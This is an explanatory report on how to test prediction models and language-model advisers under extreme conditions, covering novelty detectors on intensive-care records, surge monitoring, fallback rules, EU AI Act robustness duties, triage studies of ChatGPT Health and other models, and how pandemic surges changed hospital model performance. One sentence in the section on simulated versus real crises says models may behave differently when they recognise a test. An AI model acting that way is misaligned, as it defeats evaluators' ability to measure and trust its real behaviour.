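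An extreme event breaks the assumption because the new case doesn't come from the same process as the calibration cases. Suppose *q* is 1 GW on days below 35 °C. For a 42 °C day, the tree's interval is 61.5 to 63.5 GW, but the true load is 88.4 GW. The calculation doesn't widen the interval for the heat. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases, so the intervals can miss every extreme day and still meet the 90% target.

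The same ranking can set a detector's threshold. For *n* calibration cases, let

*p* = (1 + number of calibration cases with a novelty score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

Flagging an input when *p* is 0.02 or less will flag at most 2% of familiar inputs on average. Here the detector is meant to find failures of exchangeability. The 2% limit applies only to false alarms and doesn't indicate how many extreme inputs the detector will catch. False alarms can also far outnumber correct flags. Among 10,000 cases with 10 extreme ones, about 200 flags would be false, so even a detector that caught all 10 would have a precision of about 5%.

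### Detector results on hospital records

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (*Unmasking the Chameleons*, 2023) compared 24 detectors on two public collections of intensive care records. After filtering, eICU held 54,826 patients from many US hospitals and MIMIC-IV held 18,180. They trained three types of network to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, then tested whether the detectors could tell familiar records from unfamiliar ones.

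The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar record gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one. The familiar records come from eICU. "Low confidence" uses the softmax probability of a basic network, while the Mahalanobis distance uses the internal features of a different design, a ResNet. "Local density" compares how crowded the data are around a record and around its neighbours. The last column comes from *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), which compares a trained network with an untrained copy. Inputs that get similar responses from both fall in regions that training hardly changed.

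| Unfamiliar records | Low confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Local density | Canevaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV patients | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 | – |
| Other ethnic groups, after training on white patients | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Patients aged 70 or under, after training on older ones | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| One variable multiplied by 10 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
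| One variable multiplied by 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

As the theorem would suggest, the first column shows that the basic network becomes more confident as the variable grows, and that low confidence becomes worse than guessing at identifying unfamiliar inputs. When the collections were reversed, so that MIMIC-IV was familiar and eICU was not, the basic network's AUC was 0.13. A transformer, a newer network design, reached 0.66 on that test, but on artificial data it also became more confident as inputs moved in some directions.

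No detector did well on age or ethnicity. The detectors may not be at fault, since a patient of 69 can have much the same readings as one of 71, and the tests removed the variable that defined the groups. Multiplying a variable is a clearer test, but it barely changes values close to zero. This may explain why no detector reached an AUC of 1 even at a factor of 1,000.

Canevaro and colleagues report that their detector ranked among the top three on these medical tests. That ranking includes only detectors attached to the same transformer. In the 2023 results, the older local-density method had already scored 0.84 with one variable multiplied by 10, well above the new detector's 0.65. These results support the advice in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) to choose a detector for each application. But a hospital preparing for an epidemic would have to build its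 own test, because none of the five in the table resembles an epidemic.

How testers split the data also affects the scores. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied models that make predictions for a new table from a set of labelled example rows. If testers split the rows at random, the examples and the test rows often come from the same people, shops or regions. When the test rows that counted as familiar came from new people or groups instead, AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.16 for all eight detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and their ranking changed. In one dataset on hand gestures, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures by familiar people, 0.76 for a gesture absent from the examples and 0.51 for known gestures by new people.

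A detector that passes a random-split test may flag many ordinary patients at a new hospital. Wu and colleagues propose removing one group at a time, such as a ward, from the examples, scoring its rows against the remaining groups, and using those scores as the reference for new rows. On 14 tables, their method's AUC was 0.074 higher than that of a nearest-neighbour detector tuned to tolerate new groups. The method assumes that old and new groups are random draws from one population, which is reasonable for another ordinary ward but not for one full of patients with a new disease.

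### Surges that individual records don't reveal

All these detectors check one record at a time, so they can miss a surge of ordinary-looking patients. A detector that flags 2% of familiar patients would flag about 10 out of 480 on an ordinary day and about 12 out of 576 after a 20% rise in arrivals, a difference too small for anyone to notice.

A monitor of aggregate quantities can detect the rise by counting arrivals. Suppose patients normally arrive at an emergency department independently of each other, at an average of 20 an hour, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The standard deviation of each count is the square root of its average, which is about 4.5 for an hourly count and 22 for a daily count. The monitor raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above average.

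| Counting period | Alarm at | False alarms per year | Chance of alarm per period, 20% more arrivals | Chance of alarm per period, twice the arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 34 arrivals | 24 | 3% | 85% |
| One day | 546 arrivals | 0.6 | 90% | nearly 100% |

The hourly count is good at detecting a sudden doubling, as after a mass casualty incident, but it would take 32 hours on average to raise its first alarm for the 20% rise. The daily count usually detects that rise at the end of the first day. A hospital could run both and accept about 25 false alarms a year. The real number would be higher unless the limits also followed the time of day and the season, since arrivals are neither steady nor independent.

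The share of cases that trigger an alert is also easy to monitor, but it may barely change when something important does. At the rates measured in Michigan, the sepsis model flags 188 of every 1,000 encounters, and it would flag only 205 if sepsis became twice as common. The alert rate rises more when false alarms multiply, as they did at the Michigan hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020. An alarm on the alert rate doesn't show why the rate changed, so someone still has to examine a sample of cases.

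Missing fields can give an earlier sign of strain. If blood counts normally come back within an hour for most patients and that share drops, the laboratory is probably falling behind, and sepsis scores that depend on those counts become unreliable. This check lags by at least an hour, because a result can't be counted as late until the hour has passed.

### Operating limits and fallback

An alarm is useful only if staff know what to do next. The developer and the user can decide this before deployment by declaring operating limits, the conditions under which they have tested the system and are prepared to rely on it. Each limit needs a measurable trigger, a fallback and a named role that takes over. The entries below are illustrations based on earlier examples.

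| Declared limit | Trigger | Fallback | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecasts up to 35 °C | Weather forecast above 35 °C | Straight-line forecast plus extra reserve | Duty engineer |
| Sepsis scores with a blood count | No blood count when the score is due | Fixed checklist of vital signs | Triage nurse |
| Predicted length of stay with up to 545 arrivals a day | 546 arrivals | Current waiting times | Shift manager |

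The fallback needs testing under the same conditions as the model it replaces. At 42 °C, the straight-line forecast is still 4.9 GW too low, so the engineer also needs the extra reserve. The system also needs a rule for returning to normal. If it switches back as soon as arrivals drop to 545, it may change modes several times in a week, so a hospital might wait until arrivals have been below the limit for two or three days.

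For a single case, the fallback is often abstention, meaning the system gives no answer and passes the case on. The screen must clearly show that the system has abstained. Otherwise, a nurse using an alert system may take a missing alert as a sign of low risk.

Abstention also moves work to people. A system that abstains on 2% of 500 cases hands 10 of them to staff. If a surge doubles the number of cases to 1,000 and their unfamiliarity raises the abstention rate to 30%, the system hands over 300, thirty times as many. At ten minutes each, the extra work grows from 100 minutes to 50 hours, more than six eight-hour shifts, on a day when the hospital has no staff to spare.

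Accuracy on the answered cases does not reflect this problem, and a system can improve that accuracy by abstaining more often. A test therefore needs to report the number of handovers under surge conditions and compare it with the number staff can handle. If there are too many, switching every case to a simple rule may be better than leaving 300 patients waiting for individual review. Staff can then focus on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

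### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve robustness. It does not set a maximum error or require a specific test for heatwaves or surges.

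The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes critical infrastructure, and medical devices fall under the later date, according to TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026). Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

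It is uncertain whether the amended EU AI Act covers a grid operator's demand forecast. The Act's definition of a safety component excludes software that only optimises performance or makes a service more efficient. But a component whose failure could endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and a bad enough forecast can contribute to a blackout. For medical devices, the European Commission may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

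Technical standards are meant to turn these general duties into specific requirements, and a system that meets them will be legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies have published only the standard on quality management. The others are still in development, so developers do not yet have an official standard for testing robustness.

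## Language models as advisers in extreme cases

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many people use these models as advisers, for instance by describing their symptoms and asking whether to go to hospital.

A language model has no clear limit like the 35 °C one for the load forecasters in the earlier examples, because messages can't be ranked on a single scale. Developers also rarely publish their training data, a problem that a commentator in Medical Brief raises about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. Even with the data, it would be hard to tell which messages are unfamiliar, since a message can combine ordinary facts in a new way.

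Testers can instead vary properties of the request that they control:

| Property | What the tester changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How urgently the case needs action | A sore throat or failing breathing |
| Rarity of the combination | Familiar facts that seldom appear together | Suicidal thoughts and a list of normal blood results |
| Number of cases | Cases in one request | One casualty or 50 |
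| Length | Text surrounding the decisive facts | A short summary or a full record |
| Conflict | An instruction that gets in the way of urgent advice | "Reply with one letter" during an asthma attack |

These properties don't measure distance from the training data, but a tester can change one and hold the others fixed.

### Triage advice by severity

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage is advice that is not urgent enough, and over-triage is advice that is too urgent.

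OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 30 scenarios written by doctors. Each scenario had one version with symptoms and history only and another that added findings such as laboratory results. The team ran each of these 60 descriptions in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and added or left out an obstacle to care and a misleading remark, such as a friend's reassurance. That made 960 responses, each of which had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had set the correct levels from clinical guidelines. For half of the descriptions, only one level was correct:

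| Correct advice | Descriptions | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

The worst results were at both ends of the scale. Random error alone would have produced the opposite pattern, because a system can err in only one direction at the end levels. If a system chose one level too high in 10% of cases and one too low in another 10%, its accuracy would be 80% in the middle and 90% at the ends. The actual results suggest that the systems tended to choose levels too close to the middle. The paper says that extreme cases may be scarce in the training data, and a reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* offers a similar explanation, but neither the researchers nor the reviewer could check this against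 the data.

The 52% under-triage rate for emergencies is less reliable than it looks because it rests on only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses but ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32, all from the version with laboratory results. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would lower the rate to 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the service fails in real emergencies, because the researchers chose the conditions.

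The service recognised textbook emergencies but did badly when the danger lay in how the illness might develop, so severity alone doesn't explain the failures. In its explanations for the asthma case, the service identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

An unusual combination of facts also affected one of ChatGPT Health's safeguards, a banner with a link to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none when it also contained normal test results that had no bearing on the patient's risk. Misleading remarks had a milder effect. In borderline cases, they raised the rate of changed advice from 3% to 13%, and nearly all the changed advice was still acceptable.

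Other tests don't show the same drop at the extremes. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT sorted 150 simulated patient messages for kidney specialists by urgency, with 50 at each of three levels. It got 93% right in each of two runs. Accuracy on emergencies rose from 92% to 98% between the runs, while accuracy on non-urgent messages fell from 98% to 92%, so gaps of a few points between levels mean little in a test of this size. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of the UK's National Health Service. Both models sent all five emergencies to hospital, while the symptom checker referred one of them for a call with a nurse. Both models also rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was.

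### Answer formats and conflicting instructions

Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters and not to ask clarifying questions. According to *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies*, a blog post by the vendor iatroX, OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect typical use and said it had built the product for longer conversations.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format matters. They gave the 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows under-triage on the same four emergency descriptions.

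| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

The models' advice was more urgent than the 50% implies, although that figure appears to confirm the original result. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The four-level scale has nothing between "24–48 hours" and "now", so the two language models that scored the answers often rated this advice as "24–48 hours".

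In a separate experiment with another asthma case, the letter format made three models' results worse. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 runs when they could answer in free text. Two Claude models got every run right in both formats. No other rule in the prompt had a comparable effect.

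These results support OpenAI's objection to the format, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the kind of model that underlies ChatGPT Health, not the product itself, and they ran only one of the 16 variants of each description. On those same variants, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency out of four. The asthma case without test results remained difficult in every format, although the doctor who reviewed a sample of answers didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice.

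### Simulated mass casualty incidents

Rescuers at a bombing or a train crash often use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), a protocol that takes less than a minute per casualty. They classify people who can walk as "minor". Among the others, those who don't breathe even after a rescuer opens the airway are "deceased" or "expectant", meaning unlikely to survive. Rapid breathing, poor circulation or an inability to follow simple commands makes a casualty "immediate", and everyone else is "delayed".

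The benchmark *TRIAGE (2024)* asks language models to assign casualties to these categories. One casualty has a neck wound, doesn't follow commands, and takes four seconds to regain colour in a pressed fingertip. He is "immediate" under START both because he doesn't follow commands and because his colour takes longer to return than the usual limit of two seconds. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models (2024)* includes a triage prompt that tells the model a bomb has exploded at a football stadium, then asks it to categorise one patient.

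That tests whether a model can read a description and apply a short rule, with the disaster as background. The prompt defines "expectant" partly by the level of available care but doesn't give the number of casualties or rescuers, and the right answer for a badly injured patient may depend on those numbers. *Syn-STARTS (2025)* generates casualty descriptions automatically, which makes larger tests possible, but more descriptions help with this problem only if the test also specifies the available care.

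The consequences of errors also change. For a single patient, over-triage mostly means an unnecessary visit. But if an incident has 100 casualties, 20 of whom need immediate treatment, and the nearest hospitals can treat 22 people at once, they have room for only two over-triaged patients alongside those 20.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical casualties marked "immediate" | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
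| Others marked "immediate" | 24 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Total marked "immediate" | 44 | 22 |
| Critical casualties who wait | 10 on average | 2 |

Adviser A never under-triages, but it leaves five times as many critical patients waiting, because half of the people it marks can't get a place and nothing distinguishes the critical ones from the rest. Adviser A would score better on a test that reports only the under-triage rate.

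Rescuers also know less than hospital staff. In *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025) built two versions of a test from hospital records. One includes laboratory results, while the other keeps only what a field team might have, such as vital signs, observations and notes. Language models helped prepare the data, and separate prediction models forecast which patients would die or need intensive care. The paper reports a performance gap between the two versions. A tester could remove the same information from a language model's prompt. A fair comparison with human rescuers would give the model and the rescuers the same descriptions and time limit, and score both on the whole incident.

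### Many cases and long records in one request

A busy hospital might paste 50 records into one request. If the model got each case right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would still make one error on average, with only a 36% chance of making none. To find out whether batching also lowers accuracy on each case, a tester can submit a case alone, then place it first, in the middle and last among 10 or 50 others. The tester also needs to count omitted cases and advice given to the wrong patient.

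*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on current models, although it didn't study triage. The researchers gave each model a series of choices between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, using eleven sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the safe option is its certainty equivalent. The choices were presented either all in one conversation or each in its own. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent differed by about 1.5 tokens between the two formats, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 didn't change. Presenting several cases together can therefore change a model's answers, but results from eleven one-line choices may not apply to 50 medical records.

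The effect of length is harder to isolate, because a longer record usually contains more information. Adding test results raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%. Under-triage of emergencies also rose, from 47% to 56%, though that difference could easily be chance. A cleaner test would add irrelevant notes and vary where the decisive fact appears among them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study of six models in which the researchers point to a tendency to rely on the beginning of the input. This gives hospitals a reason to test the position of key facts, but the study covered product reviews, interviews and news, so it is a weak guide to the results they would get.

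### Risk attitudes in simulated crises

When the facts aren't enough to answer a question, advice depends on how much risk the adviser accepts. The University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026) describes a paper on this by Eric Jing Du's research group, due at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2026. The group's preprint, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026), describes closely related experiments. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through obstacles in an unknown wind, triaged simulated patients, and invested money in a changing market.

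In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers placed their decisions on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), then fitted a curve *E*(*x*) for the expected decision at danger level *x*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The measure of risk attitude is the area under this curve:

risk attitude = ∫₀¹ *E*(*x*) d*x*

The result lies between 1 and 5. It distinguishes a model that rates the danger wrongly from one that rates it correctly but still recommends accepting it. If two models both rate a patient's danger at 70 but only one recommends urgent care, they differ in risk attitude. A model that rates the same patient at 20 underestimates the danger.

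Five of the six models kept the same order, from cautious to aggressive, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive drone pilot and the most cautious adviser in triage and finance. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone ranking and either of the other two was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. One exception in six is a lot when trying to predict a model's behaviour in one crisis from its behaviour in another. The drone task is also the weakest of the three, because participants rated the danger after the flight, when they knew how it had gone.

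Du argues that the models' consistency over hundreds of repetitions points to an internal mechanism beyond simple probability. This is doubtful, since a one-line formula would be just as consistent. Consistency also varied between models. At similar danger ratings in the triage task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always made the same decision, while Grok 4 made its most common one 66% of the time.

The two accounts also differ on how much the models vary. The preprint reports a much narrower range of attitudes among models than among people, but Du says in the university's article that the variation among models was similarly large. The conference paper may cover other models. The article adds that experts who read decision logs without knowing which model produced them often misjudged how risky the model was.

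Training affects these attitudes. Du's group found that they differed significantly before and after training on human feedback. Ouyang and Yun, who studied 50 models, found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes models more averse to risk. Caution is hard to define in a surge, however. Sending a patient to hospital is the cautious choice for that patient, but sending everyone can leave no beds for those who need them most.

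The newest models mostly choose by average payoff, according to Mikaelson and colleagues. The gamble above is worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.6 tokens, which is cautious, and GPT-5.6 had one of 9.5, which the paper counts as neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than its rivals, but the figures in its table show the reverse.)

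Risk neutrality can be a poor policy in an emergency. Suppose a hospital can have 9 generators for certain or take an even chance of 20 or none. A risk-neutral adviser would choose the gamble because its average is higher. But if the hospital needs 8 generators to keep its wards running, the gamble fails half the time.

Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, so their results provide little evidence about small chances of disaster, and they caution that choices between lotteries may not predict behaviour in realistic tasks. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) raise the related question of whether a model that learns to avoid risk when little is at stake will also avoid it when the stakes are enormous.

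MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and Stanford simulated people's finances from age 22 to 90, with advice from ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The advice was generally sensible over a lifetime, but the models did poorly at adjusting spending after a shock to income.

### Failures of knowledge, calibration and instruction-following

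Advice can be wrong for different reasons, and each reason needs a different test. ChatGPT Health often identified mild or early ketoacidosis but sometimes recommended an ordinary appointment, as if the condition were only high blood sugar. This looks like a failure of knowledge, and a tester can check by asking the model directly whether mild ketoacidosis needs emergency care.

To test calibration, a tester could ask the model for the probability that each patient will need emergency treatment within a day, then compare its answers with what happened to many real patients. Invented cases can't be used for this because they have a doctor's label but no outcome.

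Even a well-calibrated model can give bad advice if its threshold for recommending action is too high. If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should recommend the visit whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanation was that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure, but proof is far too high a standard for this decision. An overly high threshold may also explain why it recommended the less urgent option 73% of the time when doctors accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24–48 hours.

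Advice that changes with the required format shows a failure of instruction-following. In the asthma case, GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models recommended emergency care in every free-text answer, but the result changed when they had to answer with a letter. The strict format did harm here, but ignoring instructions isn't a general remedy, because software that reads the letter would have nothing to act on.

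Newer models have made some of these results out of date. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice for 15 of 37 emergency patients and ChatGPT 4.0 for 8, but both models have since been replaced. The ketoacidosis failure also seems to be becoming less common. All six models in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication sent both versions of that case to the emergency department under the original rules, though they did so in only 4 of 12 runs for the asthma case without test results. Sensitivity to wording has almost disappeared in three of the four frontier models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, though only for simple gambles. The models in the Florida ranking now have successors, so its method is more useful than the order in which it places them.

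### From a simulated crisis to a real one

A simulation can prove that a failure is possible, and comparing two versions that differ in only one way can identify a cause. But simulations can't show how often the failure will occur in a real crisis.

Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. But real users can also answer questions. In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency of care depend on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading, and the test ended before the patient could supply it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies so that every model gets the same answers to its questions. Even then, the test would not show whether a frightened patient or an overworked nurse follows the advice.

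Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and published cases can enter the training data of later models, which makes improvement hard to interpret. A real crisis can also involve facts that emerged after the model's training ended. The lead researcher of the study in Live Science says that models sometimes deny events that took place after their training. A model might therefore dismiss a patient's report of a new disease in the first weeks of an epidemic. A simulation based on past epidemics would miss this problem, so testers also need cases based on events more recent than the model's training data.

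## How a surge changes outcomes, data and software

A surge can make a model's predictions wrong even when every case looks like those in the test data. The simplest reason is waiting time, which grows much faster than the number of cases once a service nears full capacity.

### Waiting times near full capacity

Suppose a clinic has one doctor, who sees patients in order of arrival and can treat 10 an hour on average. Patients arrive independently of each other, and treatment times vary at random (in the standard model, they follow an exponential distribution). As long as arrivals stay below capacity, the mean time that a patient spends in the clinic, in hours, is

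mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are per hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time in the clinic | Average number of patients there | Chance of a stay over four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 | nearly 0 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 | 0.03% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 | 2% |
| 9.6 | 2.5 hours | 24 | 20% |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 | 67% |

When arrivals rise by 20%, from 8 to 9.6 an hour, the mean time in the clinic becomes five times as long. Treatment still takes six minutes on average, so the extra time is all waiting. The share of time the doctor is idle falls from 20% to 4%, which leaves little time to catch up after several patients arrive at once.

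As in the simulated emergency department, a model that uses only patient data gives the same prediction at both rates, even though the chance of a stay over four hours has risen from 0.03% to 20%. A developer can add queue length as an input, but the model can learn its effect only from training data that include long queues.

The figures in the table are long-run averages, and the clinic would need several days at 9.6 arrivals an hour to approach the 2.5-hour figure. Above capacity, there is no stable average. If 12 patients an hour arrive for five hours, a backlog of about 10 builds up. When arrivals fall back to 8 an hour, the doctor clears only two patients an hour from the backlog, so the delays last another five hours. A fallback rule that ends as soon as arrivals return to normal would therefore end too early.

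*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes software at a London hospital that emails bed planners four times a day with the likely number of emergency admissions in the next four and eight hours. The software estimates each patient's probability of admission, then uses recent waiting times to estimate how many patients will be admitted within each period. After the pandemic began, the team had to calculate waiting times from the last six weeks only, because older data no longer reflected how long an admission took. If the estimated wait is wrong, the four-hour forecast can be wrong even when the software correctly predicts that a patient will need a bed.

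### Changes in patients, records and treatment

A surge can also change who arrives. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) studied emergency attendances at Southampton General Hospital in England from April 2019 to April 2020. When COVID-19 reached the country, fewer people walked in and fewer came with wounds or other injuries. Patients were older on average, and the hospital admitted a larger share of them. Total attendances fell, so an alarm triggered only by unusually high arrivals would not have gone off, even though patients were more seriously ill on average.

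The university hospital in Munich postponed planned operations. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) reports that emergencies rose from 18% to 23% of surgical cases during the first wave. Among patients with a recorded health grade, the share with severe systemic disease rose from 20% to 26%.

People's behaviour changes too. Duckworth and colleagues note a sudden national drop in urgent visits for strokes and heart attacks. If people wait longer to seek help, they may be at a later stage of illness than patients with the same symptoms in the model's training data. Staff also change what they record. At Southampton, they recorded vital signs for a larger share of patients after the pandemic began. In Munich, the share of surgical patients without a white blood cell count fell from 23% to 12%. The pandemic may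 not have caused all of that fall, because the earlier figure is an average over almost six years and the share stayed low after the first wave.

Shortages can change outcomes directly. Suppose each of 100 patients has a 10% risk of death with a ventilator and a 40% risk without one. A model trained when every patient like this got a ventilator predicts 10 deaths. If the hospital has only 70 ventilators, the expected number is 19, with 7 deaths among the patients who get one and 12 among the 30 who don't. A model that predicts admission to intensive care will instead overestimate when beds run short. It then seems to raise false alarms, although the patients are just as ill as before.

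A Dutch early-warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients mostly predicts a decision by staff. *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2022) defines deterioration as admission to intensive care or unexpected death within 24 hours. Of the 541 patients in six hospitals who met this definition, 539 did so by entering intensive care. Two of the hospitals sent about 11% of their patients to intensive care, while the other four sent between 16% and 19%. Differences in patients, bed supply and local policy could all contribute to this gap. The researchers simulated refitting the model every month and recalibrating it for each hospital, but its calibration slope was still only 0.79, below the ideal of 1, which means the model overstated high risks and understated low ones.

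### Ranking and calibration during the pandemic

Several research teams have checked how clinical models performed during the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko, 2026) tested a score, updated every six hours, that estimates an intensive care patient's risk of kidney injury within the next day. The table compares their results with those from Southampton and Munich, and includes only the community hospital from the 2024 study.

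| Prediction | AUC before the pandemic | AUC during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Admission from the emergency department, Southampton | 0.856 | 0.826 (spring 2020) |
| Death after surgery, Munich | 0.951 | 0.914 (April–May 2020) |
| Kidney injury, US intensive care | 0.88 | 0.84 (2020–2022) |
| Kidney injury, German hospital | 0.904 | 0.898 (2020) |
| Sepsis, German hospital | 0.964 | 0.955 (2020) |
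| Delirium, German hospital | 0.969 | 0.972 (2020) |

All of these models could still rank patients. The drop in Southampton is small but larger than chance would explain. In Munich, only 22 patients died during the first wave, and the uncertainty range for the AUC runs from 0.871 to 0.957. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, halved there from 0.144 to 0.074. That is more worrying because this measure normally rises when deaths become more common, as they did slightly, but it is based on the same 22 deaths.

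The German results come from an easier test than live use. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues scored each patient at the end of the hospital stay, when the record was complete, and averaged the results over whole years, which could hide a few bad weeks. They also found no significant change in net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, but they had first adjusted the data so that each condition was equally common every year. That adjustment removes one of the ways a surge affects decisions. The sepsis alert rate at the community hospital did rise, but the rise began before the pandemic.

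The US kidney-injury score stayed calibrated during the pandemic and still ranked patients correctly by risk. Its calibration slope was 0.94 for patients admitted in 2020–2022, even though kidney injury followed 17% of the predictions in that group, compared with 12% in the development data. On pre-pandemic data from seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States, the AUC was 0.82 and the score understated risk until the team recalibrated it. Moving to other hospitals therefore affected the score's performance more than the pandemic did.

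Hourani and colleagues call the pandemic period a real-world stress test, but it may have been a mild one. Neurology units supplied 49% of the pandemic data, compared with 14% of the development data, and sepsis was less common than before, so the group may not resemble an intensive care unit full of COVID-19 patients. For the patients who did have COVID-19, the AUC was 0.82. Although the score flagged 76% of the periods in which kidney injury followed within a day, it detected only 31% of injuries more than six hours ahead.

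AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can stay high while calibration fails. Suppose 200 patients come to an emergency department each day. A model correctly gives half of them a 10% chance of admission and the other half a 50% chance. Then beds become scarce, doctors admit only more serious cases, and every patient's odds of admission halve.

| | Lower-risk patients admitted | Higher-risk patients admitted | Total admissions | AUC |
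|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Scarce beds | 5 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 39 | 0.73 |

The AUC hardly changes, since the second group remains more likely to need a bed, so the model is almost as good as before for a doctor deciding whom to see first. But it still forecasts 60 admissions, 21 too many, which would badly mislead a manager who uses it to plan beds.

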